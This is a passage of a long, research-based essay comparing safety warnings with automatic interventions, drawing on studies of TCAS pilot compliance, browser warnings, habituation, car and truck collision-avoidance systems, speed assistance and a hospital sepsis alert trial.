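Much of the disagreement between supporters of warnings and supporters of automated action is about facts. Both sides need to know how often the detector is right in ordinary use, at the moment it would have to warn or act.

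They also need to know how much harm a needless action does, and whether an automatic system can wait for better evidence and still act in time.

The most important question is whether users respond more often to true warnings than to false ones. Billings expected skilled pilots to know when the machine was wrong, but the engineers who gave up on warnings in the F-16 had seen pilots ignore them or respond too late. Counting dismissed warnings does not answer this question, because users should dismiss false ones. Researchers have to measure responses to true and false warnings separately, among people who have used the system long enough to form habits.

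## Whether people act on warnings, and on the right ones

The usual measure of a warning is the share of users who act on it, but this does not show whether users act on the right warnings. Aviation is a good place to start because radar can record both the warning a crew receives and what the aircraft does in the seconds after it.

### Pilots and TCAS

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the timings above 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, TCAS announces traffic so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. With 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew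 hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

International rules require pilots to follow an advisory at once unless that would endanger the aircraft. But on most aircraft the manoeuvre happens only if the pilots fly it themselves.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, measured how pilots responded to collision-avoidance advisories. They used a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours and examined the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond.

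The first edition of the study, in 2020, classed only 38% of advisories as followed and about a third as flown in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal reported that pilots' and controllers' associations called the trend alarming. Much of the alarm came from the study's original counting method, now called Method A, which compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS required, regardless of what the aircraft had been doing before.

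An aircraft may be descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to climb. The standard allows the pilot five seconds to react. If the pilot takes all five and then pulls up at the expected quarter of g for three seconds, the vertical speed changes by about 1,450 feet per minute. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still descending at about 550 feet per minute, even though the pilot has responded correctly.

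A later edition added Method B, which calculates what a pilot could have achieved by then. For a climb advisory, with v₀ as the vertical speed at the start, the target after eight seconds is

min(v₀ + 3 × 483 − 300, 1,200) feet per minute.

The 483 is the change in vertical speed per second, and the 300 allows for errors in the radar data. The target for the descending aircraft is about −850, so its pilot counts as following the advisory if the descent has slowed to 850 feet per minute or less. A response counts as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* shows that the share of opposite responses falls from 34% to 1% on this measure. IATA, the airlines' association, now recommends Method B.

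The table gives the Method B results after eight seconds for the 894 advisories to climb, descend or level off.

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Weak response | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 624 | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

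Under the revised method, the most frightening finding disappears, but pilots still followed only just over half of advisories properly. They did much better with advisories to level off, which many were about to do anyway, than with advisories to climb or descend. Pilots in level flight did worst. Of 38 aircraft in level flight that received an advisory to climb or descend, two followed it and 24 did not respond at all.

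EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports that when an earlier version of TCAS said "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", many pilots adjusted it the wrong way. The level-off advisory replaced that wording, and none of the 624 responses to it in the radar study went against the instruction. The study has no matching figures for the old wording, so it cannot show how much the change helped.

Following the advice seems to have kept aircraft further apart. Among the closest encounters with a descend advisory, the average vertical gap was 393 feet in the five cases where pilots followed it and 250 feet in the nine where they did not respond. These are small samples, and nobody knows how close each pair would have come without TCAS.

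### Which advisories pilots ignore

Many advisories are unnecessary. TCAS has no access to controllers' instructions, so it may issue an advisory when two aircraft are closing fast in height, even if one has been told to level off 1,000 feet from the other and is about to do so. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. American pilots may decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it.

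Londner and Moss studied 80,955 American encounters in which TCAS first told the crew to climb or descend. Pilots responded in 56% of them. The researchers counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a much easier test than EUROCONTROL's.

Some of the failures to respond look sensible. On approaches to parallel runways, where TCAS often gives needless advisories and crews can often see the neighbouring aircraft, 45% of pilots responded, compared with 62% elsewhere. Only 29% responded when an advisory required them to reverse a climb or a descent, which is harder to defend because the need to reverse makes an advisory less convenient but no less likely to be right.

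To estimate the effect on safety, Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters chosen because they were dangerous. In one version every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory had the same 66% chance of responding. In another the chance varied with the circumstances, as it had in the radar data. The risk of collision was higher in the second version, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would have helped most.

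This is only indirect evidence that pilots do not pick out the right advisories. The response rates came from mostly harmless encounters, and a pilot who sees that a collision is close may respond more readily than pilots do in the model.

EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed pilots about why they had not followed advisories. Of about 3,800 who answered, 1,387 had received an advisory in the previous five years, and around 15% of those had failed to follow one. The main reason, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. In another 15% the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the cases might be legitimate.

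Sight gives pilots independent information for recognising a false advisory, but it is less reliable than it seems. A pilot has little chance of telling whether the aircraft in view is the one that set off the advisory, or of judging its path in the time available, and so may confidently reject a correct advisory.

The survey suggests that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories, a much lower share than the radar data suggest. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since a pilot who responds weakly may well remember having followed the advice. The respondents were also volunteers recalling events from up to five years before. They reported that the type of advisory made no difference to whether they followed it, but the radar data show that it does.

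### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

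The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed theirs. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction to descend, then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, 36 seconds after the advisories. All 71 people aboard died.

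Both crews were following the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean the controller came first. The 757's operator had clear instructions to follow TCAS. German investigators listed these contradictory rules among the systemic causes, along with staffing in Zurich.

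The accident shows a danger in leaving each crew to decide. A TCAS advisory is right only if the other crew follows its own advisory, or at least does not do the opposite. The 757's descent would have been safe if the Tupolev had climbed. IATA now recommends that crews follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

### Letting the autopilot follow the advice

Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. If the autopilot is off, the cockpit displays guide the pilot through the manoeuvre. Airbus says it developed the function because crews sometimes did not follow advisories, or manoeuvred too weakly or too strongly. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and a third of A320-family aircraft had it, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

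SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European research programme in which Airbus took part, uses simulation to estimate the benefit of automatic responses. In the baseline, which assumed that 20% of pilots ignored advisories and the rest followed them perfectly, the risk of a near collision with TCAS was 32% of the risk without it. If every aircraft with TCAS responded automatically within four seconds, the figure fell to between 11% and 15%.

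Nearly all of that gain came from the pilots who would otherwise have ignored the advisory. When the simulation assumed that those pilots would also prevent the autopilot from responding, the risk stayed at 30% to 32%. Faster and more consistent flying by the others barely affected the risk, and an autopilot that took seven seconds to respond increased it.

These results favour automated action over advice, but they come from a model in which the automatic response always works. They also depend on pilots not cancelling it. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2014), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, calls for a warning before any automatic change of path and for the pilot to be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre.

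Airbus also has a function that slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned altitude, so that fewer needless advisories occur. According to an Airbus engineer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, more than half of European advisories arose in the two situations the function addresses. Reducing needless advisories could increase pilots' trust more than instructing them to obey.

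### Web browsers

People who see browser warnings lack a pilot's training but have plenty of time to decide. Browsers warn about sites on a list of known threats, such as phishing pages that imitate a bank to steal passwords. They also warn when a site's security certificate is faulty, because an attacker might be intercepting the connection.

Early phishing warnings were easy to miss. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory. Among those who saw a warning that interrupted them and made them choose, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a warning that did not force a choice.

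*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used field data on more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings to measure how often users continued to the site anyway.

| Type of warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| Faulty certificate | 33% | 70% |

These figures describe browsers in 2013, and later versions look quite different. Even then, most users turned back at warnings about malicious software and phishing, contrary to the common belief that people click through every warning.

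Most certificate warnings are false alarms, so the fact that users ignored 70% of Chrome's is less bad than it looks. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) found that causes other than attacks, such as a wrongly set clock on the user's computer, triggered hundreds of millions of needless warnings a month. Users were therefore ignoring the less reliable kind of warning more often, as they should. The data cannot show whether they also recognised the few certificate warnings that were genuine.

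Users' judgement also cannot explain why Chrome users continued past the same kind of warning at twice the rate of Firefox users. Design probably accounts for some of the gap. Firefox made users take more steps to continue, and it could remember a site they had already accepted, which spared them repeated warnings.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, making the button for going back prominent and the route for continuing less obvious. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that nearly 30% more users in total chose the safe option, but that the redesign failed in its other aim of getting people to understand the warning. It made people more likely to obey without giving them a better way to tell an attack from a wrongly set clock. The change therefore works well for people who can easily do without the site, but poorly for someone who needs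 it.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Security Warnings in the Field* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users to explain their reactions just after they had seen a real warning. Their reasons varied widely with the situation, and no single failure, such as habit, explained why people continued. The obvious design faults were gone by then, but a collection of smaller misunderstandings remained.

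### Labels on consumer products

A label on a bottle of drain cleaner carries the same warning for careful and careless users. It doesn't detect anything, so there are no false alarms for users to recognise. Researchers can instead measure whether people behave more safely with the label than without it.

*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) pooled experiments that compared a warning with no warning, and found that people behaved more safely when there was a warning. This does not show that a warning label works as well as a safer product, such as a bottle that a child cannot open.

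*Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) distinguished between noticing a label, reading it, remembering it, judging the danger and complying. Vivid design and good placement helped people notice a label, while compliance depended on how much effort or expense it required. A manufacturer that wants people to wear gloves may therefore do better to put a pair in the box than to print the warning in larger type.

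In most such experiments, people use an unfamiliar product once, for a few minutes, so the results provide little evidence about someone who has used the same cleaner for ten years.

### Repetition and false alarms

Repetition can weaken even a warning that is always right. The brain responds less to something it has already seen, an effect called habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured this in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by repeatedly showing computer security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after only the second showing. It dropped less for warnings that looked different each time.

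Less brain activity does not necessarily mean less safety. But in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people over several days and found that their attention to warnings recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment on mobile phones, they also found that people heeded warnings more often when the appearance varied than when it stayed the same. Varying the appearance is one of the few remedies for habituation that researchers have tested outside the laboratory, but it would work badly in a cockpit because pilots need to recognise an alarm instantly.

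False alarms give people a reason to doubt the next warning. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those whose alarms were mostly false ignored most of them.

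Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false, even though it feels reasonable. If 75% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 75% of them, the person is right in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 63% of cases, but would be right in 75% by responding to every alarm. If only 25% are true, a person who matches responds to a random 25% and misses three quarters of the real dangers.

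In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and estimated that people are better off without an aid when its accuracy is below about 70%. Designers should be careful with that figure because it covers all the aid's judgements, including the times it gives no warning, and comes mostly from experiments in which the events were common. When dangers are rare, even an aid that is 99% accurate overall gives mostly false alarms.

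Laboratory evidence, such as the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, suggests that false alarms worsen users' behaviour more than misses do. This doesn't show that false alarms cause more harm, because one miss may kill more people than thousands of false alarms.

### Telling true warnings from false

Air traffic controllers provide the clearest evidence that people can tell true warnings from false ones. Their radar screens warn them when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 of these alerts at American control centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). They found that about 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

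Controllers at the centres with the most false alarms did not respond more slowly or neglect more true alerts than controllers elsewhere, which suggests that false alarms had not taught them to ignore alerts. They did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that these were true alerts. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

The controllers could do this because they could see all the traffic and knew what each aircraft was about to do. The students in the alarm experiment had much less information, and a pilot who receives a TCAS advisory has only seconds to respond. These cases suggest that false alarms can ruin a warning but don't always. The British train drivers had a clear view of the signals and still cancelled the horn by habit, so having the information is not enough if the routine response takes no thought. It is similarly unclear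 whether people who override most medical alerts or approve every permission prompt are considering each one or responding by habit.

### Following advice that is wrong

A user can also fail by trusting a machine too much, as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did. Experts make the same mistake.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested specialists who read breast X-rays. They chose films on which a computer aid that marks suspicious areas often made errors. When the aid left a cancer unmarked, readers using it made the right decision only about a fifth of the time, while readers who saw the same films without it were right nearly half the time. The missing marks made readers less accurate than having no aid, although the films were deliberately difficult and the aid would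 have performed better on an ordinary sample.

Modern AI gives reasons for its advice, which might help people spot mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half.

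The doctors failed to filter out many of the AI's errors, even though they had time to think, could consult other sources and had all taken a course on checking AI output critically. The study compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not show how they would have done without AI advice.

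## Warnings and automatic intervention on the road

For several years, carmakers sold some cars that only warned of a likely collision and others that also braked automatically. Ordinary drivers bought both kinds in large numbers, so crash records allow a more direct comparison than the histories of the F-16 or the British railways do.

### Collision warnings with and without braking

The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which the US government and carmakers have pooled data since 2018. MITRE, a non-profit company, analyzes the data. Aukema, Berman and colleagues matched equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police crash reports from 13 states for the partnership's first study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They found 2.4 million vehicles that had crashed.

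The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used the number of cars hit from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic. A collision warning does little to prevent a car from being hit this way, but the risk rises with time spent in traffic. They compared the number of cars that ran into the vehicle ahead with the number hit from behind, for cars with and without each system. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the model of car.

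The table shows the estimated reduction in front-to-rear crashes compared with cars that had neither system, with 95% intervals.

| Crashes counted | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% (13 to 20) | 49% (48 to 50) |
| With any injury | 19% (13 to 25) | 53% (51 to 54) |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 21% (−7 to 41) | 42% (33 to 50) |

The warning alone clearly reduced crashes, and combining it with automatic braking reduced them much more. For every 100 crashes among cars with neither system, there would be about 84 with the warning alone and 51 with both. Adding automatic braking therefore removed about 39% of the crashes that remained with the warning alone. For serious and fatal crashes, the estimate for the warning alone is too uncertain to compare.

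PARTS's 2025 update, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, covered 98 million vehicles and 16 states, and again found a 49% reduction for cars with automatic braking. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for model years 2021 to 2023. The update has no new figure for warnings alone, because few newer cars have a collision warning without automatic braking. More than 90% of new vehicles had both by 2023, according to PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)*. The first study's 16% may therefore still be the best estimate of the effect of a collision warning alone in American cars.

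How well automatic braking works depends on the road and the driver. In the first study, it cut crashes by 50% on straight roads but by only 34% on curves, where the sensors may lose the vehicle ahead, and by only 34% for drivers aged 75 and over. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) suggests similar weaknesses. Cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of the striking cars in crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers, though the study did not estimate how many crashes the brakes prevented.

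The reduction in injury crashes is also uneven. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a 55.3% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with at least a moderate injury, but only 41.8% in those with a serious or fatal one. The worst crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed for. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists has so far reduced crashes that injured them by only 8.5%.

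### How far to trust the crash figures

Cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and their drivers may be more careful. The counts in the 2025 update show how much such differences matter. Among cars with braking, 115,248 struck the vehicle ahead and 364,432 were struck from behind. Among cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350. The unadjusted reduction is

1 − (115,248 / 364,432) / (467,649 / 618,350) ≈ 0.58,

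or 58%, compared with 49% after adjustment. Some of the apparent benefit therefore came from other differences between the cars, their drivers and the roads they used. The adjustment cannot remove all of these, since police reports don't record how cautious a driver usually is. But hidden differences would have to be very large to account for the whole of a 49% reduction, or for the gap between 16% and 49%.

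Using struck cars as the measure of exposure has a less obvious weakness. If a car brakes falsely and the car behind hits it, the method counts the crash as exposure, not as harm caused by the system. Suppose automatic braking prevented no crashes but caused 10% more cars to be struck from behind. The method would still show a 9% reduction. However, a later analysis that used the mileage of individual vehicles instead found a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% by the usual method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. If automatic braking had caused many more cars to be struck, the mileage figure should have been clearly lower.

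The records also show only which systems the factory installed. A driver may have switched the system off before the crash, so the estimates measure the effect of owning a car with the system, which is probably smaller than the effect of having it on.

Every PARTS car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the study measured the effect of adding braking to a warning. It does not show how many crashes were avoided because drivers reacted to the warning. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, came closer to separating the two effects in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2017). A Volvo system that braked at low speeds without first warning the driver cut the rate of rear-end crashes by 43%. In other makes, warnings alone cut it by 27%, and warnings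 with braking by 50%. The Volvos were compared with different models, so the ranking is rough, but it suggests that braking without a warning can provide most of the combined system's benefit.

### Lane warnings and steering

A second comparison is between lane departure warning, which beeps or vibrates when the car crosses a lane marking without signalling, and lane keeping assistance, which also steers the car back. In the first PARTS study, the warning alone reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road by 3%, with an interval from −2% to 8%, so it may have had no effect. The warning with steering reduced them by 8% (5% to 12%). In the 2025 update, the reductions were smaller, at 2% (−1% to 5%) for the warning alone and 5% (3% to 8%) for the warning with steering.

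The intervals overlap and the steering estimate depends heavily on the adjustments, so these results don't establish that steering works and warnings don't. Without the adjustments, the counts in the update would suggest that cars with the warning and steering had 32% fewer of these crashes. Adjusting for newer cars and other differences reduces this to 5%, and a small error in the adjustment could double that figure or wipe it out. Struck cars are also a poorer measure of exposure here, because cars tend to leave the road on fast rural roads but to be hit from behind in traffic.

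Automatic steering may do more to prevent deaths. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, found that models with both the warning and automatic steering were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road departure crash. The interval runs from 2% to 42%, and other safety equipment on the same cars may account for part of the effect. Too few cars had only the warning to estimate its effect separately.

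IIHS, the insurers' institute, has found better results for warnings. Its *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) reports that lane departure warnings cut relevant crashes by 11% and relevant injury crashes by 21%. Cicchino, who did the research, compared crashes per insured vehicle and controlled for the driver's age, gender and insurance risk. She included sideswipes and head-on collisions, which PARTS left out because police reports often do not show which car drifted first. Including them could explain part of the disagreement, since a driver who hears a warning may have time to avoid an oncoming car but still run off a narrow road. The cars were also older, with crash data from 2009 to 2015.

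The same article reports a much larger reduction, 86%, in fatal crashes, but that analysis did not control for who was driving. Adding those controls lowered the estimate for crashes of all severities from 18% to 11%, so the 86% deserves little weight. Insurance data are less favourable. *Advanced driver assistance*, from the institute's sister organisation HLDI, says that lane departure warnings have not reduced claims. However, claims don't record the type of crash, so a small fall in one type could easily go unnoticed among the others.

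Blind spot detection, which lights a signal when another vehicle is alongside, also leaves the response to the driver. Cicchino found that it reduced lane-change crashes by 14%. This warning is easier to obey than one that calls for sudden braking or steering, because the driver is usually awake, is about to change lanes deliberately and only has to wait.

IIHS examined 631 crashes in which drivers drifted out of their lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, for example because they had fallen asleep or become ill. A loud tone may wake a sleeping driver, but one who has had a heart attack, like an unconscious F-16 pilot, cannot respond to it. Steering assistance might keep that driver's car in its lane for a while, but the car would still have to stop.

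### Drivers who switch the system off

Aukema and colleagues cite evidence that lane systems may be switched off about half the time, whereas most drivers leave collision warnings and automatic braking on. Lane warnings sound more often, usually because the driver has cut a corner or changed lanes without signalling. In those cases the system has correctly detected that the car crossed a lane marking, but the warning isn't useful to the driver.

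If drivers switch lane warnings off, crash figures could hide much of the warnings' benefit. Suppose a warning is on for half of all driving, has no effect when off, and the underlying risk is the same in both halves. The 11% reduction in crashes found by IIHS would then be a 22% reduction while the system is on, and the 21% reduction in injury crashes would be 42%. A study of Volvos in Sweden found a 53% reduction in injury crashes, and Cicchino estimates that constant use would bring the American results into line with such earlier findings.

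The same reasoning does not explain the small PARTS result. Doubling the 2% estimate gives only 4%, and doubling the top of its interval gives 10%. Either the warnings in those cars did little to prevent single-vehicle crashes even when they were on, or the drivers who most needed them had switched them off.

Drivers seem to be becoming more tolerant of systems that steer the car back into its lane. David Kidd, a scientist at IIHS, told Auto Service World that many are starting to trust them. These systems can make small corrections silently, which may annoy drivers less than a warning tone. A system that performs slightly worse in tests can prevent more crashes than a better one if drivers are more likely to leave it on.

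### Large trucks

In heavy trucks, warnings appear to prevent crashes about as well as automatic braking. USDOT's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises a comparison of about 25,000 trucks run by 62 companies between 2017 and 2019. Cameras on the trucks recorded the crashes, and the researchers knew how far each truck had driven, so they did not have to use struck vehicles as a substitute for mileage.

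| System | Reduction in all crashes | Reduction in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | 22% | 44% |
| Automatic braking | 12% | 41% |

Both systems are designed to prevent rear-end crashes, and for those crashes the difference between them is only three percentage points. At least seven points of the ten-point gap in the first column, where warnings look nearly twice as good, must therefore come from other types of crash, such as sideswipes, where a forward collision system should matter much less. The gap more likely arose because the companies that bought the two systems differed in their drivers, routes or safety rules.

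The similarity in the rear-end figures still needs explaining, since braking worked far better than a warning in cars. Eric Teoh, who did the study for IIHS, told Heavy Duty Trucking (*IIHS*, 2020) that it surprised him and suggested that professional drivers might be part of the reason. They have more training and practice, and in these fleets they also drove under a video safety programme. A driver has an extra reason to respond to a warning if their employer can watch a recording of them ignoring it. The systems also varied between companies.

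Among trucks with a warning system, the warning had sounded in 31% of the rear-end crashes that still happened. Among trucks with automatic braking, the system had intervened in 43%. So in most of these crashes the system had done nothing, and better responses from drivers would not have helped. When either system did respond, the truck lost more than half its speed before the impact. Teoh still favours automatic braking, because braking too late to prevent a crash can still make it less severe.

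### Following distance and other habits

A warning system could also change how people drive when it isn't sounding. They might learn to leave more room, or they might come to rely on the tone and look away more often. Crash rates include both effects but don't separate them.

Research on warning systems has found both increases and decreases in following distance. In *Effects of an In-Vehicle Collision Avoidance Warning System on Short- and Long-Term Driving Performance*, Ben-Yaacov, Maltz and Shinar (2002) gave drivers a device that sounded when they were too close to the car ahead. Drivers tended to overestimate their distance, but after a short time with the device they left longer gaps, and they still did so six months later.

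Sayer and colleagues at the University of Michigan lent cars with several warning systems to 108 drivers for the *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems* field test (2011). The warnings were silent at first, which gave a baseline for each driver. Once they were on, lane departures fell from 14.6 to 7.6 per 100 miles. But the share of time drivers spent within one second of the vehicle ahead rose slightly, from 21% to 24%.

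The purpose of the warning may explain the difference. Drivers learn what a safe gap is from a device that sounds whenever the gap is too short. A collision warning sounds only when a crash is near, so a driver can follow closely for an hour without hearing it and may assume the gap is safe. The lane warning gave frequent feedback about a habit that is easy to correct. Similarly, IIHS's *Stay within the lines* (2017) reports that alerts increased teenagers' use of turn signals. The increase of three percentage points in close following is small, and the field test was too small to show how either change affected crashes.

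### Speed assistance

Speeding raises a different problem because drivers often know they are doing it. Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the limit, which it gets from a digital map or by reading road signs. An advisory system warns the driver when the car exceeds the limit, and a limiting system restricts the car's speed. Most limiting systems let the driver override them by pressing the accelerator hard.

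Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, used British driving trials and the known relation between speed and crashes to predict how each type of system would affect injury crashes. Such crashes would fall by about 10% if every car had an advisory system, by about 10% with a limiter that drivers could choose whether to use, and by 20% with a limiter they could not override. These predictions suggest that who makes the final decision matters more than whether the system can act.

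Later trials support both parts of that result. A New South Wales government trial with more than 100 vehicles, published in 2010, found that advice alone reduced speeding in 89% of them. Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What Benefit Does Intelligent Speed Adaptation Deliver?*, studied British drivers who drove for several months with a limiter they could override. The limiter greatly reduced speeding, but drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed. Evidently, many people slow down when they know the limit, and those who don't are also the most likely to override a limiter.

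European Union law has required speed assistance in every new car since July 2024, but it lets manufacturers choose whether the system warns the driver or intervenes. The car may sound a tone or vibrate after a visual signal, push the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, or slow down automatically. With any of these methods, the driver must be able to override the system and switch it off, and it must come on again the next time the car starts. Drivers therefore remain in control, but speed assistance stays on unless they switch it off on every trip, whereas a lane warning switched off once may stay off for years.

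A speed limiter can also detect the wrong limit, for instance when it reads a sign meant for a side road, and a car that slows to 30 km/h on a motorway is dangerous. Letting drivers override the limiter therefore has a safety purpose, besides accommodating those who want to speed.

### Warnings that hand back control

Unlike the usual warning, a takeover request comes while the car is driving itself. The car warns the driver to take control when it encounters something it cannot handle.

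In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulator, 26 people travelled along a motorway at 70 mph and took over when prompted. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7, so a system designed around the typical driver would give the slowest drivers far too little time.

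People respond faster but less well in an emergency. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. Reaction time alone can therefore make a takeover look safer than it is, because a driver may have a hand on the wheel after two seconds without having checked the next lane.

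A driver who ignores a collision warning is no worse off than one without the system, but if a driver ignores a takeover request and the car stops controlling itself, nobody is driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, therefore requires the car to keep driving after it issues the request. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but except in an emergency it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to do so. Most drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over in less than ten seconds, but the slowest took longer. If the driver never responds, the car may stop in a motorway lane, where traffic could hit it from behind.

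## Warnings to clinicians and patient outcomes

Hospitals can randomly assign which patients' doctors see an alert and then count deaths, whereas studies of warnings in cars have to adjust for differences between the people who buy them and the people who don't. Researchers have run randomized trials of alerts for sepsis, kidney injury and abnormal heart tracings. Nearly all of these trials compare a warning with no warning, because hospitals rarely let a machine start a treatment by itself.

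### The SCREEN sepsis trial

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids can save the patient, but the first signs are easy to miss on a busy ward. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert for use in five Saudi hospitals. The software gives a patient one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness, and the alert goes off if the patient gets two points within 12 hours.

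The nurse then sees a prompt to tell the patient's doctor and to record that the doctor knows. A doctor who opens the patient's file has to record whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Answering "yes" silences the alert for 24 hours, and answering "no" silences it for 12. If the doctor chooses "remind me later", the alert returns the next time the doctor opens the file.

The trial, called SCREEN, had a stepped-wedge design. The researchers randomly divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. For the first two months, the software ran on every ward but displayed no alerts. The alerts then became visible in one more group every two months until all the wards had them. This design suits a hospital that plans to install a system everywhere. Researchers can compare wards with and without the alerts in the same two months, and each ward with itself before and after.

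Critical Care Reviews, which appraises medical trials, summarises results for 60,055 patients. After adjustment, patients on wards with a visible alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% interval 7% to 23%). This is about one fewer death for every 206 patients.

| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert silent | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
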